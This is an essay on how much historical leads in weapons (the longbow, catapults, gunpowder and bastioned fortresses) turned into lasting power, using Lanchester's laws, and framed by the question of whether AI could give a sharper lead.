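# Lopsided technological advantage in history, from catapults to gunpowder, and whether AI would produce a sharper one

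## What turns a better weapon or tool into lopsided power?

A lopsided technological advantage is a lead in weapons or tools that lets one group overpower others who lack them. Historians and political scientists have studied such leads mainly through war and conquest, including the catapults of the ancient Mediterranean, gunpowder, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the industrial weapons of the nineteenth-century empires, and the atomic bomb. Some inventions helped small forces beat large ones, while others reached every serious rival before the inventor had gained much from them, or were only partly used for generations.

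Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more urgent. In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin of Russia said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The political scientist Michael Horowitz opens *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with that remark, then asks whether any such lead would last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Judging such claims requires some knowledge of how earlier leads worked, and separate terms for several things people often confuse.

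### Edge, power and discontinuity

A technical edge is an advantage in tools that engineers can measure in tests, such as longer range, faster fire or lower cost. A power asymmetry exists when one side can impose its will on another that cannot do the same in return. It shows only in people's actions, such as surrendering or paying tribute.

A technological edge and lopsided power can each exist without the other. The British navy gained an edge by inventing the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, as Horowitz recounts, it was the world's best at fighting with battleships and at first imagined carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare and gave them most of the power. The war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BCE) shows lopsided power without a technological edge. Both sides used much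 the same heavy infantry and type of warship throughout, as the ancient historian Devereaux (2026) points out in *What Thucydides Really Thought About Technology and War*, yet the war ruined whole cities. The Syracusans did strengthen the bows of their ships before they destroyed an Athenian fleet in their harbour, but Devereaux finds that the new bows played no apparent part in that victory.

A discontinuity is a jump that delivers at once the progress that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. It is measured against the technology's own past, so if rivals make the jump together, neither gains an edge. Slow change, on the other hand, can leave a laggard helpless. In *Cavalry to Computer*, the defence analyst Krepinevich (1994) estimates that the move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships with turbines took roughly half a century, compared with roughly fifteen years for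 nuclear weapons together with their missiles and doctrines. A navy that kept its wooden ships through those fifty years would still have been outmatched by the end.

### Five questions

Five questions help to sort the historical cases, and the same five apply to AI.

1. How large was the edge?
2. How long was the monopoly period, the time between one side's first effective use of the technology and its rivals' possession of it or of a working counter?
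3. How many activities did the technology affect?
4. Could its owner turn it into lasting political control?
5. How did opponents reply?

The English longbow of the fourteenth century gave England a large and long-lasting advantage. The six-foot yew bow could pierce a horseman's armour and outranged enemy weapons. France, until then the dominant military power, failed to exploit the new infantry warfare until late in the fifteenth century, Krepinevich writes, more than a hundred years after the English victory at Crécy in 1346. The bow was easy enough to copy, but it was hard to match the pool of archers England had built up over decades of fighting the Scots and the Welsh. Still, the longbow was useful only for winning battles, and it did not give England lasting control of France. By 1442 the French government was spending over twice as much on artillery as on more traditional equipment,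 and in 1453 England lost the Hundred Years' War.

How long a monopoly lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology to other users by trade, copying, theft or independent invention. Secrecy can delay it. The Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary that a Syrian engineer named Kallinikos had brought them, and Roland, a historian of technology, calls it the only truly secret weapon of the ancient and medieval world in *War and Technology* (2009). More often, money and habit slow diffusion. Horowitz argues that its speed depends on how much a new way of fighting costs and how far an army must reorganise itself, and upset its own elites, to use it. He also expects technology with commercial roots to spread faster than technology from purely military research. Krepinevich concludes from six centuries of cases that "monopolies are transient", though the longbow shows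 that they can last a long time.

Breadth matters because rivals can counter a weapon that does one thing with a defense against that one thing. A missile destroys targets, while electricity and the internal combustion engine, which Horowitz compares to AI, went into thousands of other products, military and civilian. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, meaning that they are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and lead to further inventions.

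Winning battles and governing the losers are separate tasks, as Iraq recently showed. In the first Gulf War, in 1991, Saddam Hussein sent a conventional mechanised army against a better one of the same kind and lost. In the second, insurgents turned to assassination, sabotage and terror. According to Roland, these low-tech methods remained effective until the United States adapted its own technology to counter them. Opponents can thus respond to a better weapon without matching it. Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian, considered this normal. He argued that people offset deadlier weapons by changing how they fight, an analysis The Dupuy Institute extends to robotics and AI.

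Some technological advantages also help defenders more than attackers, so they keep a country safe without winning it an empire. The offence-defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with the technology of the day. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann defined it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. A ratio of three means that an attacker must spend three times what the defender has spent. Horowitz notes that machine guns proved useful in attack when only one army had them, but when both had them, along with barbed wire, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War. As a weapon spreads, its first owner loses the monopoly, and a weapon that once helped conquest can make it ruinous.

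### Lanchester's laws: how large must an edge be?

Small forces with better weapons recur throughout this history. *Aircraft in Warfare*, by the British engineer Lanchester (1916), gives the classic account of how much better the weapons must be to make up for smaller numbers. Lanchester first published the argument in the opening months of the First World War.

Suppose that two forces shoot at each other in the open and that everyone on each side can aim at someone on the other. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting. One fighter in force A disables *a* opponents per minute, and one fighter in force B disables *b*. Each side then loses people at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

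dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant.

The quantity on the left stays the same throughout the fight. If it is positive, force B runs out first. If it is zero, the two sides wear each other down together, which is a draw. So the strength of a force is its effectiveness per head times the *square* of its numbers. A force facing *k* times its own number needs *k*² times its enemy's effectiveness per head to draw.

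Numbers are squared in Lanchester's law because the smaller side delivers less fire and each of its members also receives more. Lanchester gives the example of 1,000 men who catch an equally well-armed enemy of 1,000 in two halves. They lose only about 134 men against the first 500, and the remaining 866 then destroy the second 500. Their total loss is 293 men, whereas a single battle of 1,000 against 1,000 would have been a draw. His other example concerns weapons. If one machine-gunner does the work of sixteen riflemen, it takes 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen under the square law, compared with about 63 by simple division. More are needed because each gunner draws the fire that the enemy would have spread over four riflemen, and so lasts a quarter as long.

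Hand-to-hand fighting works differently. One man ordinarily faces one man, and the surplus waits its turn behind the line. If F pairs are fighting at any moment, then

dA/dt = −bF  and  dB/dt = −aF,

so a dA = b dB, and the constant quantity is aA − bB. Strength is now effectiveness times plain numbers, and a force facing *k* times its own number needs only *k* times the effectiveness. This is the linear law. It holds on any front so narrow that the larger army cannot bring its extra people to bear, and also for fire at an area in which the enemy is somewhere hidden, since a bigger force there offers more bodies to hit.

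If 100 fighters face 1,000 in the open, the square law applies. A draw then requires 100² × a = 1,000² × b, so each of the hundred must be worth 100 opponents. In a narrow place the linear law applies, so a draw requires 100 × a = 1,000 × b, and each must be worth 10. Krepinevich counts as many as ten great upheavals in warfare since the fourteenth century and says that they often raised the effectiveness of armed forces tenfold or more. A tenfold edge is enough for the hundred to hold a narrow place against the 1,000, but it is only a tenth of what they would need in the open.

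The better-armed few should therefore look for confined ground or long range, and the many should try to close in. Lanchester reached this conclusion with some surprise. In his example, 100 machine-gunners face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where each side fires at an area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and must lose. If they rush forward until everyone can pick a target, they can lose half their number on the way and still win, because their fighting strength is then 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000.

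Biologists have since tested how terrain affects fights between ants. Lymbery and colleagues, in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), ran simulated battles and then set small armies of large ants against large armies of small ones. The large ants did better on complex ground. According to *Ant warfare*, an account from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the simulations used the video game Age of Empires II. The account likens the result to the story of the Spartans holding the pass at Thermopylae.

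Human battles fit the equations less neatly. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) discusses two sets of historical battles, and the ratio of forces was not a good predictor of who won in either set. One difficulty is that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, some closer to the square law and some to the linear law. Analysts sometimes compromise with an exponent of 1.5, which means that a side outnumbered ten to one would need each of its units to be about 32 times as effective. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the square law in *Air Power Review* against data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey it, although Lanchester had expected it to because there is no cover in the air and many machines can converge on one. They did find a consistent difference between attacking and defending, which the basic equations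 do not include.

The laws are best read as describing what an edge in weapons must achieve when nothing else helps, but other factors usually do help or hurt. In the equations, both sides fight to the last man, so morale has no effect. After their defeat in the harbour at Syracuse, the Athenians still had enough ships for another battle, perhaps more than the enemy had, but Devereaux stresses that the crews refused to board them. The equations also leave out surprise, because everyone is awake and shooting from the start. They leave out supply too, so soldiers without food or ammunition count at full value, and a force far from home has the most trouble getting either.

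Allies change the calculation more than any of these, and an invader who can split the other side doesn't need a vastly better weapon. Lanchester's rule for a mixed force is to add up the square roots of its members' individual strengths and square the total. If the 100 fighters have 400 allies who are no better than the enemy's 1,000, each of the 100 needs to be worth 36 opponents to match the enemy, instead of 100. If the 400 allies come over from the enemy's own ranks, the figure drops to 4.

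### Does technology decide the outcome?

Many accounts of superior weapons rest on technological determinism, the view that technology by itself drives history. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Jedlička (2026), criticizing scenarios about AI in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes strong and weak forms of the view. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has the greater influence.

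Roland rejects both, although he thinks that technology changes the conduct of war more than any other factor. He suggests that Alexander the Great would understand nearly everything a commander in Afghanistan needed to know in 2008, except the equipment. But equipment does not determine how people fight or who wins. Roland prefers the medievalist Lynn White's image that a new technology opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. White's example was the stirrup, which reached Europe in the eighth century. He argued that it let a heavily armed rider put his full force behind a lance, and that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel took church land to support such warriors. Critics accused White of claiming that the stirrup produced feudalism, but he had called it a catalyst, which acts only on what a society already contains. Roland adds that someone must also decide to open the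 door. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States, separated by water from their likely enemies, developed strategic bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters to protect their armies.

In a later article, *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020), Roland goes further and concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. That is hard to dispute for individual rulers but less persuasive for a group of rival states, as Roland's own best example shows. After war chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, states either adopted them or, in his words, "ceased to compete in interstate war". Milner and Solstad argue similarly in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed the adoption of technology in general, because they fear being vulnerable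 to their rivals.

Choices largely determine who gains from an invention and how soon, as the British carriers showed, but competition better explains why monopoly periods end. By 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and the Hittites could bring an estimated 5,000 chariots between them to the battle of Kadesh, which was indecisive. The chariot lost its dominance within a century, and historians still disagree about whether the cause was iron weapons, new infantry tactics, or the expense of the horses.

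## Did the catapult change who held power?

Catapults entered Mediterranean warfare almost nine centuries after the battle of Kadesh, during a long struggle for Sicily between the Greek city of Syracuse and Carthage. At first Carthage had the better siege equipment. In the last years of the fifth century BCE, its armies used wheeled towers and battering rams against several Greek towns on the island. According to the historian Duncan Campbell, quoted in Babelio's *Citations de Duncan B. Campbell*, this experience prompted Dionysius I, the ruler of Syracuse, to build his own siege train.

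In 399 BCE Dionysius began gathering craftsmen to make ships and weapons in bulk. Diodorus, a Sicilian historian who wrote more than three centuries later, describes the effort in a passage quoted in *The Sieges of Alexander the Great*. Dionysius commandeered craftsmen from the cities he controlled and offered high wages to others from Italy, Greece and even Carthaginian territory. They filled the porticoes, the gymnasia and the back rooms of the temples. Soedel and Foley (1979), in *Ancient Catapults*, treat this as a research and development programme with teams of specialists and financial incentives.

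The first catapult was probably the *gastraphetes*, or belly-bow. According to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, its bow had a wooden core with sinew on the front and horn on the back, and was too stiff to draw by arm. The builders fixed the bow to a wooden stock with a slider that ran along it and was attached to the bowstring. The archer rested the front of the slider on the ground and used his full weight to force it back, then laid an arrow on top and pulled a trigger. Maguire's *Ancient Artillery* puts the effective range at 200 to 250 metres and says an ordinary composite bow reached somewhat less than 250, so the belly-bow's advantage seems to have been more in force than in distance. Later builders mounted bigger bows on stands and drew them with winches.

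### Motya, 397 BCE

Dionysius took his new weapons to Motya, a Carthaginian base on an island about a kilometre off western Sicily. Diodorus, translated in Livius' *Diodorus on the Fall of Motya*, says he had 80,000 infantry and almost 200 warships, though ancient historians often inflated such figures. His men had dragged the warships ashore when Himilco, the Carthaginian commander, arrived with 100 of his own. Dionysius refused to launch inside the harbour because the entrance was so narrow that his ships would have met the whole enemy fleet a few at a time, much like the divided army in Lanchester's example. His soldiers instead hauled the ships overland to open water. Archers and slingers on board held Himilco off, and so did catapults on the shore, which caused "great dismay, because it was a new invention at this time". Yet Diodorus says Himilco retreated because the Syracusan fleet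 was twice the size of his.

In the siege itself, the catapults drove defenders off the battlements while rams broke the wall. Even then the Motyans held out. They barricaded the lanes, shot from the rooftops, and for days fought hand to hand on gangways that the Greeks lowered from six-storey towers. Dionysius finally got in by a trick. Every evening he had a trumpet sound the end of the day's fighting, until the defenders were used to it, and then he sent picked troops up ladders in the dark. The Greeks then overwhelmed the defenders with their greater numbers. The catapults had helped the men with the rams and ladders, but those men still had to take the city.

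Syracuse may not have invented the catapult. The usual date of 399 BCE rests on one sentence in Diodorus. In *Artillery and Prophecy*, Kingsley points out that Diodorus soon afterwards has the same workshops building catapults "of all kinds", so the craftsmen presumably knew some of those kinds already. E. W. Marsden, the main authority for the usual date, took the phrase to mean kinds of *bolt*. Kingsley replies that the earliest machines needed bolts of one fixed weight and shape, and he suspects that the word "invented" came from Ephorus, an earlier historian who was too ready to name inventors. He also finds it strange that a two-year-old device was so formidable at Motya, but that argument is weaker, since a large and well-paid workshop can improve a machine a good deal in two years.

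Other scholars share the doubts. Campbell (2011), in *Ancient Catapults*, warns that handbooks have mistaken working hypotheses about the catapult's origin for facts, and Cuomo, in *The sinews of war*, thinks people probably used catapults in ancient Mesopotamia. Kingsley himself concludes only that catapults were first produced and used on a major scale in the western world from 399 to 397. Motya is therefore the right starting point for measuring the monopoly period, whoever built the first catapult.

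### The torsion spring

A bow stores energy by bending, which limits its power. Around 350 BCE, engineers found that they could store more energy in twisted rope. This probably happened under Philip II of Macedon, though Campbell thinks people repeat that hypothesis too confidently. The engineers wound two skeins of rope tightly on a stout wooden frame, pushed a rigid wooden arm through each, and joined the ends of the arms with a bowstring. When the crew winched the string back, the arms twisted the skeins, which snapped the arms forward on release. Animal sinew made the best rope, though women's hair also worked if its owner had kept it well oiled.

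With torsion springs the edge became substantial. Maguire gives arrow-shooting machines a maximum range of about 500 metres, more than twice that of a hand-held bow, and a German general who rebuilt one in the early 1900s could reliably hit a man-sized target at 100 metres. Larger machines threw stones, typically of up to 26 kilograms, about 200 metres before the first bounce. Greek engineers eventually worked out how big the spring had to be:

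D = 1.1 × ∛(100W)

Here D is the diameter of the spring in dactyls (about 19 millimetres each) and W is the weight of the stone in minas (about 0.44 kilograms each). A 26-kilogram stone weighs 60 minas, so the spring should be 20 dactyls (385 millimetres) across. A stone ten times as heavy needs a spring only 2.15 times as wide. But a machine enlarged by that factor in every direction contains ten times as much timber and sinew, and even the 26-kilogram size was expensive. One faithful reconstruction weighs ten tons, and Maguire estimates that the original needed more than half a tonne of sinew rope.

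Macedon was slow to build machines of this size. According to *The Sieges of Alexander the Great*, Philip had only arrow-shooters when he besieged Perinthus, on the Sea of Marmara, in 340 BCE, and stone-throwers first appeared under his son Alexander at Halicarnassus six years later. At Perinthus, Philip's arrows drove the defenders from the battlements and his rams brought down part of the wall. The defenders built a second wall behind it and fell back through streets terraced up a hill. Byzantium and the Persian governors across the water sent them soldiers, supplies and catapults, and Philip gave up the siege.

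Alexander did better at Tyre in 332 BCE, but the siege took seven months. Tyre was an island like Motya, with catapults of its own, and Alexander also built a causeway to it. The city fell only after fleets from Cyprus and the other Phoenician ports joined him, letting him blockade it and bring rams against its walls by ship. At Halicarnassus he took the town, but a Persian fleet still held the sea, and part of the garrison stayed in the citadels for months. Better artillery helped him, since stones could damage walls that arrows could not, but control of the sea predicts the result of these four sieges better than the quality of the catapults does.

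### Copies and thicker walls

Dionysius hired the catapult's makers from across much of the Mediterranean, including his enemy's territory, so he could hardly have kept it secret. An Athenian inventory lists catapult bolts by about 370 BCE, and by the middle of the century a Greek manual on defending cities mentions catapults as a known danger. His monopoly therefore lasted less than thirty years. The torsion spring spread faster. Athenian records from between 338 and 326 BCE list catapults with sinew springs, so Macedon's monopoly on them lasted at most about twenty-five years and perhaps only a few.

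Defenders also rebuilt their cities. Aristotle advised in his *Politics* that a city needed the strongest possible walls against the new missiles and siege machines. He added that defenders had to keep inventing because attackers did. Weapons and Warfare's *Military Technology* calls this the ancient equivalent of an arms race. Engineers recommended walls at least three metres thick, with ditches and other outworks to keep stone-throwers at least 160 metres away. Defenders also built towers for catapults to fire back at the besiegers, whose stone-throwers were easy targets because they were the size of a small house. In 305 BCE Demetrius, a Macedonian prince known as the Besieger, attacked Rhodes with some of the largest siege engines of antiquity. The Rhodians, supplied by sea, held out for a year until he made peace.

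### The longbow and the argument over causes

Kelly DeVries (1997), a historian of medieval warfare, criticized his own field in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*. He observed that nobody claims the machine gun, the tank or the submarine won the First World War, and that scholars argue even over whether the atomic bomb ended the Second. Yet historians of earlier periods, he argued, still called weapons invincible, decisive or revolutionary, and lost sight of the soldiers and their commanders. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, agrees that military historians can slip into determinism without stating it, especially when they write about military revolutions.

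DeVries distinguishes effective weapons, which are useful in battle, from invincible ones, which defeat whatever the enemy brings against them, and decisive ones, which determine who wins. His best-known example is the English longbow. Historians since at least the sixteenth century had credited it with victories from Dupplin Moor in 1332 to Agincourt in 1415, won by archers who could shoot ten flights of arrows a minute. DeVries accepts that the longbow was effective, but he thinks the archers' main job was to disrupt a charge and funnel the attackers towards the English men-at-arms, who did the heavy fighting.

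He later tested this view against the chronicles of Agincourt. In *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt*, DeVries (2015) shows that French writers agreed that arrows scarcely harmed men in good armour. But the arrows wounded the horses, which bolted back through the French vanguard and broke its line. Mud slowed the men on foot, and the English archers then dropped their bows and attacked with lead-covered mallets. English chroniclers gave the bow more credit. Thomas Walsingham described arrows felling Frenchmen by fifties and sixties, and Tito Livio Frulovisi thought the arrows had saved the English line. Even so, an English chaplain who was present has Henry V say before the battle that he wants no more archers. Later writers, including Shakespeare, changed this to a refusal of more men of any kind.

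Modern experiments haven't settled whether arrows could pierce plate armour. They did in a 2005 trial at the UK Defence Academy, but DeVries disputed the trial's methods. In a television test, arrows shot from 25 feet penetrated half an inch at most.

All this is good evidence that the longbow was not invincible by 1415, and it should lower confidence in Krepinevich's account, in which the bow defeated armour. It is much weaker evidence that the bow was not decisive. If arrows made the horses bolt, and the bolting horses broke the French line, then arrows helped cause the defeat whether or not they pierced breastplates. DeVries's conclusion about Agincourt, that the men "alone" determine victory and defeat, therefore does not follow from his evidence. Clifford Rogers, one of the historians DeVries had criticised, defended the longbow's killing power in a 1998 reply.

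DeVries restated his case in *Catapults Still Aren't Atomic Bombs* (2019). In the same issue of the journal *Vulcan*, David Zimmerman's *Neither Catapults nor Atomic Bombs* (2019) considered the question for warfare since the Industrial Revolution. Roland rejected determinism in judging these two papers. He also recommended language that would let historians describe more carefully the factors that shape warfare and affect its outcome. Technology can still be a cause on this view, because a factor that affects the outcome is a cause. It is then useful to ask how much a given weapon contributed, which can differ from weapon to weapon. Roland allows that the hydrogen bomb may prove to be a "war-stopper", which no earlier weapon was.

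### Who gained from the catapult?

The catapult was a fairly small cause of changes in who held power. It had at most about twice the range of a bow, and it was slow. A Roman arrow-shooter had a crew of two and managed three or four shots a minute, so per man it shot at most a fifth as fast as a longbowman. This made it weak in the open, where numbers count heavily under Lanchester's square law, and more useful at a wall or a river, where the enemy could not close in. At the river Jaxartes in Central Asia, in 329 BCE, Alexander used catapults to drive nomad horsemen back from the far bank so that his infantry could land. Otherwise the early machines served mainly in sieges, and they had no use outside war.

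Catapults gave Dionysius little lasting control. Soon after Motya fell, the Carthaginians beat his fleet off Catana and besieged Syracuse. *Battle of Catana (397 BC)* records that other Sicilian Greeks deserted him. Disease in the Carthaginian camp helped save Syracuse. Carthage kept western Sicily, and the two sides fought over the island for generations.

Macedon is a harder case. Soedel and Foley link catapults to the rise of large empires, which is somewhat plausible because a king could pay for ten-ton stone-throwers and the specialists to run them more easily than a small city could. But Philip and Alexander also had the best infantry and cavalry of their day, and they beat the Greek and Persian armies in the field with little help from artillery. Catapults probably sped up the conquest by shortening some of the sieges that followed. They could not protect a state that had lost its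 allies and its armies. In the second century BCE, before its last war with Rome, Carthage tried to avoid destruction by disarming and handed over some two thousand catapults from its walls, but Rome destroyed the city anyway.

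## Why did gunpowder take centuries to overturn the castle?

Gunpowder eventually gave besiegers far more force than catapults powered by twisted sinew, but about four centuries passed between the first published recipes and the first guns that could reliably bring down a strong stone wall. The recipes appear in the *Wujing Zongyao*, a military manual that officials of China's Song dynasty compiled in 1044. They mix charcoal and sulphur with saltpetre (potassium nitrate), which gives off oxygen when heated, so the powder burns even inside a closed tube. The best mixture is about three-quarters saltpetre, but these recipes had half or less. The powder burned fiercely but exploded weakly, and Song soldiers used it mainly on arrows and in bombs that catapults threw.

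In 1132 the defenders of the Chinese city of De'an used fire lances, tubes on poles that shot flame at anyone within a few metres. Later makers added pellets to the charge and replaced bamboo with metal. By the late thirteenth century they had a true gun, in which the powder drives out a projectile that fills the barrel. The oldest surviving examples are small bronze guns from the Mongol Yuan dynasty.

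The first certain evidence of guns in Europe dates from 1326. How they got there is unclear, since no reliable record mentions guns in the Middle East before the 1360s or in Russia before 1382, and both lie between China and western Europe. A few historians therefore suspect that Europeans invented the gun independently. Most think it came from China, partly because Europe had none of the long series of bombs and fire lances that led up to the gun in China. If the surviving guns are a fair guide to when the gun was invented, China had guns for less than fifty years before Europe did.

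### Building a gun that could break a wall

An English manuscript of 1326–27 shows one of the first European guns, a vase-shaped pot shooting a large arrow. Such weapons could frighten a garrison but did little damage to its walls. For most of the fourteenth century, the trebuchet was better at breaking walls. This catapult used a heavy counterweight and could throw stones of 100 kilograms or more. The saltpetre in gunpowder was expensive, and loose powder separated into its ingredients during transport and burned unevenly in the barrel. The stone balls fired from guns often shattered on impact.

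Gunmakers first tried building bigger guns. From the 1370s they made bombards, huge guns of iron bars bound with hoops like a wooden cask. Mons Meg, a bombard made for the Duke of Burgundy in 1449, weighs nearly seven tonnes and fired stones of more than 150 kilograms. Guns like this could wreck a castle wall, but they travelled only a few kilometres a day and needed a crane to lift them into place, so a ruler with one bombard could threaten only one castle at a time.

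Over the fifteenth century, several improvements made guns stronger and smaller. Powder-makers learned to wet the mixture and dry it into grains, called corned powder. The ingredients could no longer separate, and the gaps between the grains let the flame spread quickly through the whole charge. The new powder was violent enough to burst many of the older hooped barrels, which gave founders a reason to cast guns in one piece from bronze.

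They also made the barrels longer. The gas pushes the ball only while the ball is inside, so the energy it gains is the average force times the length of its run:

½mv² = F × L

Here *m* is the mass of the ball, *v* its speed on leaving the gun, *F* the average force on it and *L* the distance it travels along the barrel under that force. If the force stayed the same, doubling the distance would raise the speed by about 41 per cent. The real gain was smaller because the pressure of the gas falls as it expands.

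Cast-iron balls replaced stone ones in the later fifteenth century. Iron is nearly three times as dense as building stone, so a stone ball is about 40 per cent wider than an iron ball of the same weight. An iron ball rarely breaks, and because it is smaller, it fits a narrower gun and hits about half the area of wall.

Finally, the guns became easy to move and aim. Weapons and Warfare lists French guns of 1461 among the first on wheeled carriages, along with some that the Swiss captured from Charles the Bold of Burgundy in the 1470s. Founders then cast barrels with two prongs, called trunnions, on the sides just forward of the centre of gravity. The barrel tipped up or down on these, as Weapons and Warfare explains. To aim left or right, the crew lifted the tail of the carriage and swung it round. By the 1490s artillery had nearly the form it would keep for 350 years.

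The improvements depended on each other. Iron shot was of limited use without strong powder, and strong powder was dangerous without a strong barrel. This explains much of the delay, and it also means that no single invention marks when guns gained the advantage over walls.

### Constantinople, 1453

The most famous victory of the bombards came before most of these changes were complete. Constantinople, the capital of what remained of the Byzantine Empire, had a double land wall built in the fifth century. It was about six kilometres long, with an inner wall about five metres thick and a wide ditch in front. The Ottoman sultan Murad II attacked the city with cannon in 1422 and failed, although a revolt at home also helped draw him away.

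His son Mehmed II arrived in April 1453 with about 70 guns and perhaps 80,000 men. The emperor, Constantine XI, had around 7,000 men to hold the land wall and a longer line of walls along the water. A Hungarian founder named Urban had offered to make cannon for Constantine, who could not afford him. Urban instead cast a bronze gun for Mehmed that was about eight metres long and threw stones of roughly half a tonne. Its crew could fire it only about seven times a day.

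The guns knocked down long stretches of the outer wall. Each night the defenders filled the gaps with timber, rubble and barrels of earth, and the stone balls sank into this soft barrier without doing much damage. The defenders also beat off several assaults and found the tunnels that Mehmed's miners dug. A chain across the harbour mouth kept out his fleet until 22 April, when his men dragged about 70 ships overland into the harbour, much as Dionysius had moved his fleet at Motya. Constantine then had to send some of his few soldiers to the harbour wall. The city fell on 29 May, after 53 days. Mehmed attacked the broken section of the wall in three waves before dawn, and the Genoese commander there was wounded and left his post.

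Judging by the failed siege of 1422, guns were probably necessary for Mehmed's victory at Constantinople in 1453, but they were far from sufficient. He had about eleven men for each defender. Under Lanchester's linear law, which suits fighting on a narrow front, each defender had to be worth about eleven attackers for a draw, and an intact wall might have given him that advantage. In the open, where the square law applies, each defender would have had to be worth about 130. Every breach made the fight somewhat more like one in the open. A garrison of 30,000 could have defended the breaches in shifts while also repairing them, and might well have outlasted the guns.

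### Charles VIII in Italy

In September 1494, Charles VIII of France crossed the Alps to claim the kingdom of Naples. EBSCO's *Charles VIII of France Invades Italy* puts his standing army at 40,000 to 50,000 men, though most estimates of the force in Italy are nearer 25,000 or 30,000. He brought around three dozen siege guns of the new type. The University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494* calls these bronze guns the secret of his success.

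The best-known account of the French guns is by the Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini. He wrote that they kept pace with the marching army because they were pulled by horses, where the Italians used oxen. The gunners set them up quickly, fired at short intervals, and did as much damage in a few hours as Italian guns used to do in as many days. Taken literally, that is at least a tenfold advantage. Guicciardini called the guns "rather diabolical than human", but he was eleven at the time of the invasion and wrote some forty years later, when everyone knew what had followed.

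The first demonstration came at Mordano, a castle in the Romagna that sided with Naples. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Itinerary of Charles VIII in Italy, 1494-1495*, the garrison might have expected to hold out for weeks or longer. The French broke in and sacked it on 20 October. In February 1495 they took about eight hours to storm Monte San Giovanni, on the Neapolitan border, which was said to have once withstood a seven-year siege. Charles entered Naples the same month.

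Charles's guns fired at only a few places on the road to Naples. Milan had invited him in, the ruler of Florence handed over his border fortresses, and the pope let the army through Rome. Niccolò Machiavelli repeated the joke that Charles had conquered Italy with a piece of chalk, because his officers needed only to mark the houses where the troops would sleep. *The Romagna campaign of 1494* notes that both writers of the time and more recent scholars explained the French success by the poor state of Italian armies or by Italy's political divisions. Some historians still attach great importance to the invasion, and Albert (2026), in *The First Gunpowder Wars*, treats it as the end of the Middle Ages and the start of modern warfare.

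Fear of the guns connects these two explanations. A town that had heard about Mordano had good reason to surrender, so a few short sieges could win Charles many other towns without a fight. The effect did not last once Charles's opponents found allies. Venice, Milan, the pope, Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor formed a league against him in March 1495, and by July the king of Naples was back in his capital.

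Charles fought his way home past the league's army at Fornovo that month. In 1495 the new guns were still mainly useful against walls. It had rained heavily, and Philippe de Commynes, a French diplomat who was present, thought the guns on both sides together had killed fewer than ten men. This makes it hard to accept the claim in Weapons and Warfare that Fornovo was probably the first battle in which artillery was really effective.

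### The angled fortress

Castle-builders had made their walls high to stop ladders and thin to save stone, and both features now helped attacking gunners. Italian engineers had been working on the problem since before the invasion. They eventually developed a low fortress with thick walls and pointed corners, later called the *trace italienne*. They sank the wall into a deep ditch so that enemy gunners could see only its top. They packed many metres of earth behind a facing of brick or stone, because earth stops a cannonball, as the barrels had at Constantinople. The wall's broad top also held the defenders' heavy guns, whose recoil could shake a narrow medieval tower to pieces.

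The pointed corners removed blind spots. Defenders on a tower cannot easily shoot attackers at its foot, so they rely on fire from the towers on either side. But a square or round tower blocks some of that fire. The lines of fire that just graze its sides meet some distance in front of it, and men with picks or explosives can work safely in the triangle between that point and the tower.

The engineers filled that triangle with solid fortress, creating the bastion, a platform shaped like an arrowhead. Each of its two outer faces lies along the line of fire from a neighbouring bastion, so a gun there can sweep the face from end to end. Guns on the short sides of the arrowhead sweep the straight wall between bastions. Defenders can then hit attackers at any point along the wall from another part of the fortress, provided that the bastions stand within a few hundred metres of each other.

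The full design was very expensive. In the 1530s Pope Paul III planned to surround Rome with eighteen bastions, but gave up after one of them cost 44,000 ducats. Siena, a small republic, began refortifying its territory in the 1550s and spent so much that it had too little left for an army to relieve the city. It surrendered to the emperor's forces in 1555 and lost its independence. Fortresses could protect a state from sudden conquest, but their cost could also help ruin it, and it had large effects on taxes and governments.

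The design spread with Italian engineers, who were building in the Low Countries by the 1530s. The historian Geoffrey Parker counted twelve towns there with completely new walls by 1572, and eighteen with mostly new ones. Sieges became long again. Siena held out for about fifteen months before hunger forced it to surrender. Ostend, on the Flemish coast, held out from 1601 to 1604 while the Dutch supplied it by sea, as allies had once supplied Rhodes.

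In Italy, then, the attacker's advantage was short-lived. Defenders found a cheap countermeasure long before most towns could afford bastions. In 1500 the people of Pisa dug a ditch and built an earth bank behind their old wall, and a French and Florentine force that broke through the wall could get no further. In 1509 Padua, with improved earthworks, held off Emperor Maximilian I and more than a hundred guns. Guicciardini put the turning point later. He wrote that from 1494 until 1521 a ruler who lost the open country also lost the state, and that the defence of Milan then showed that a city could resist.

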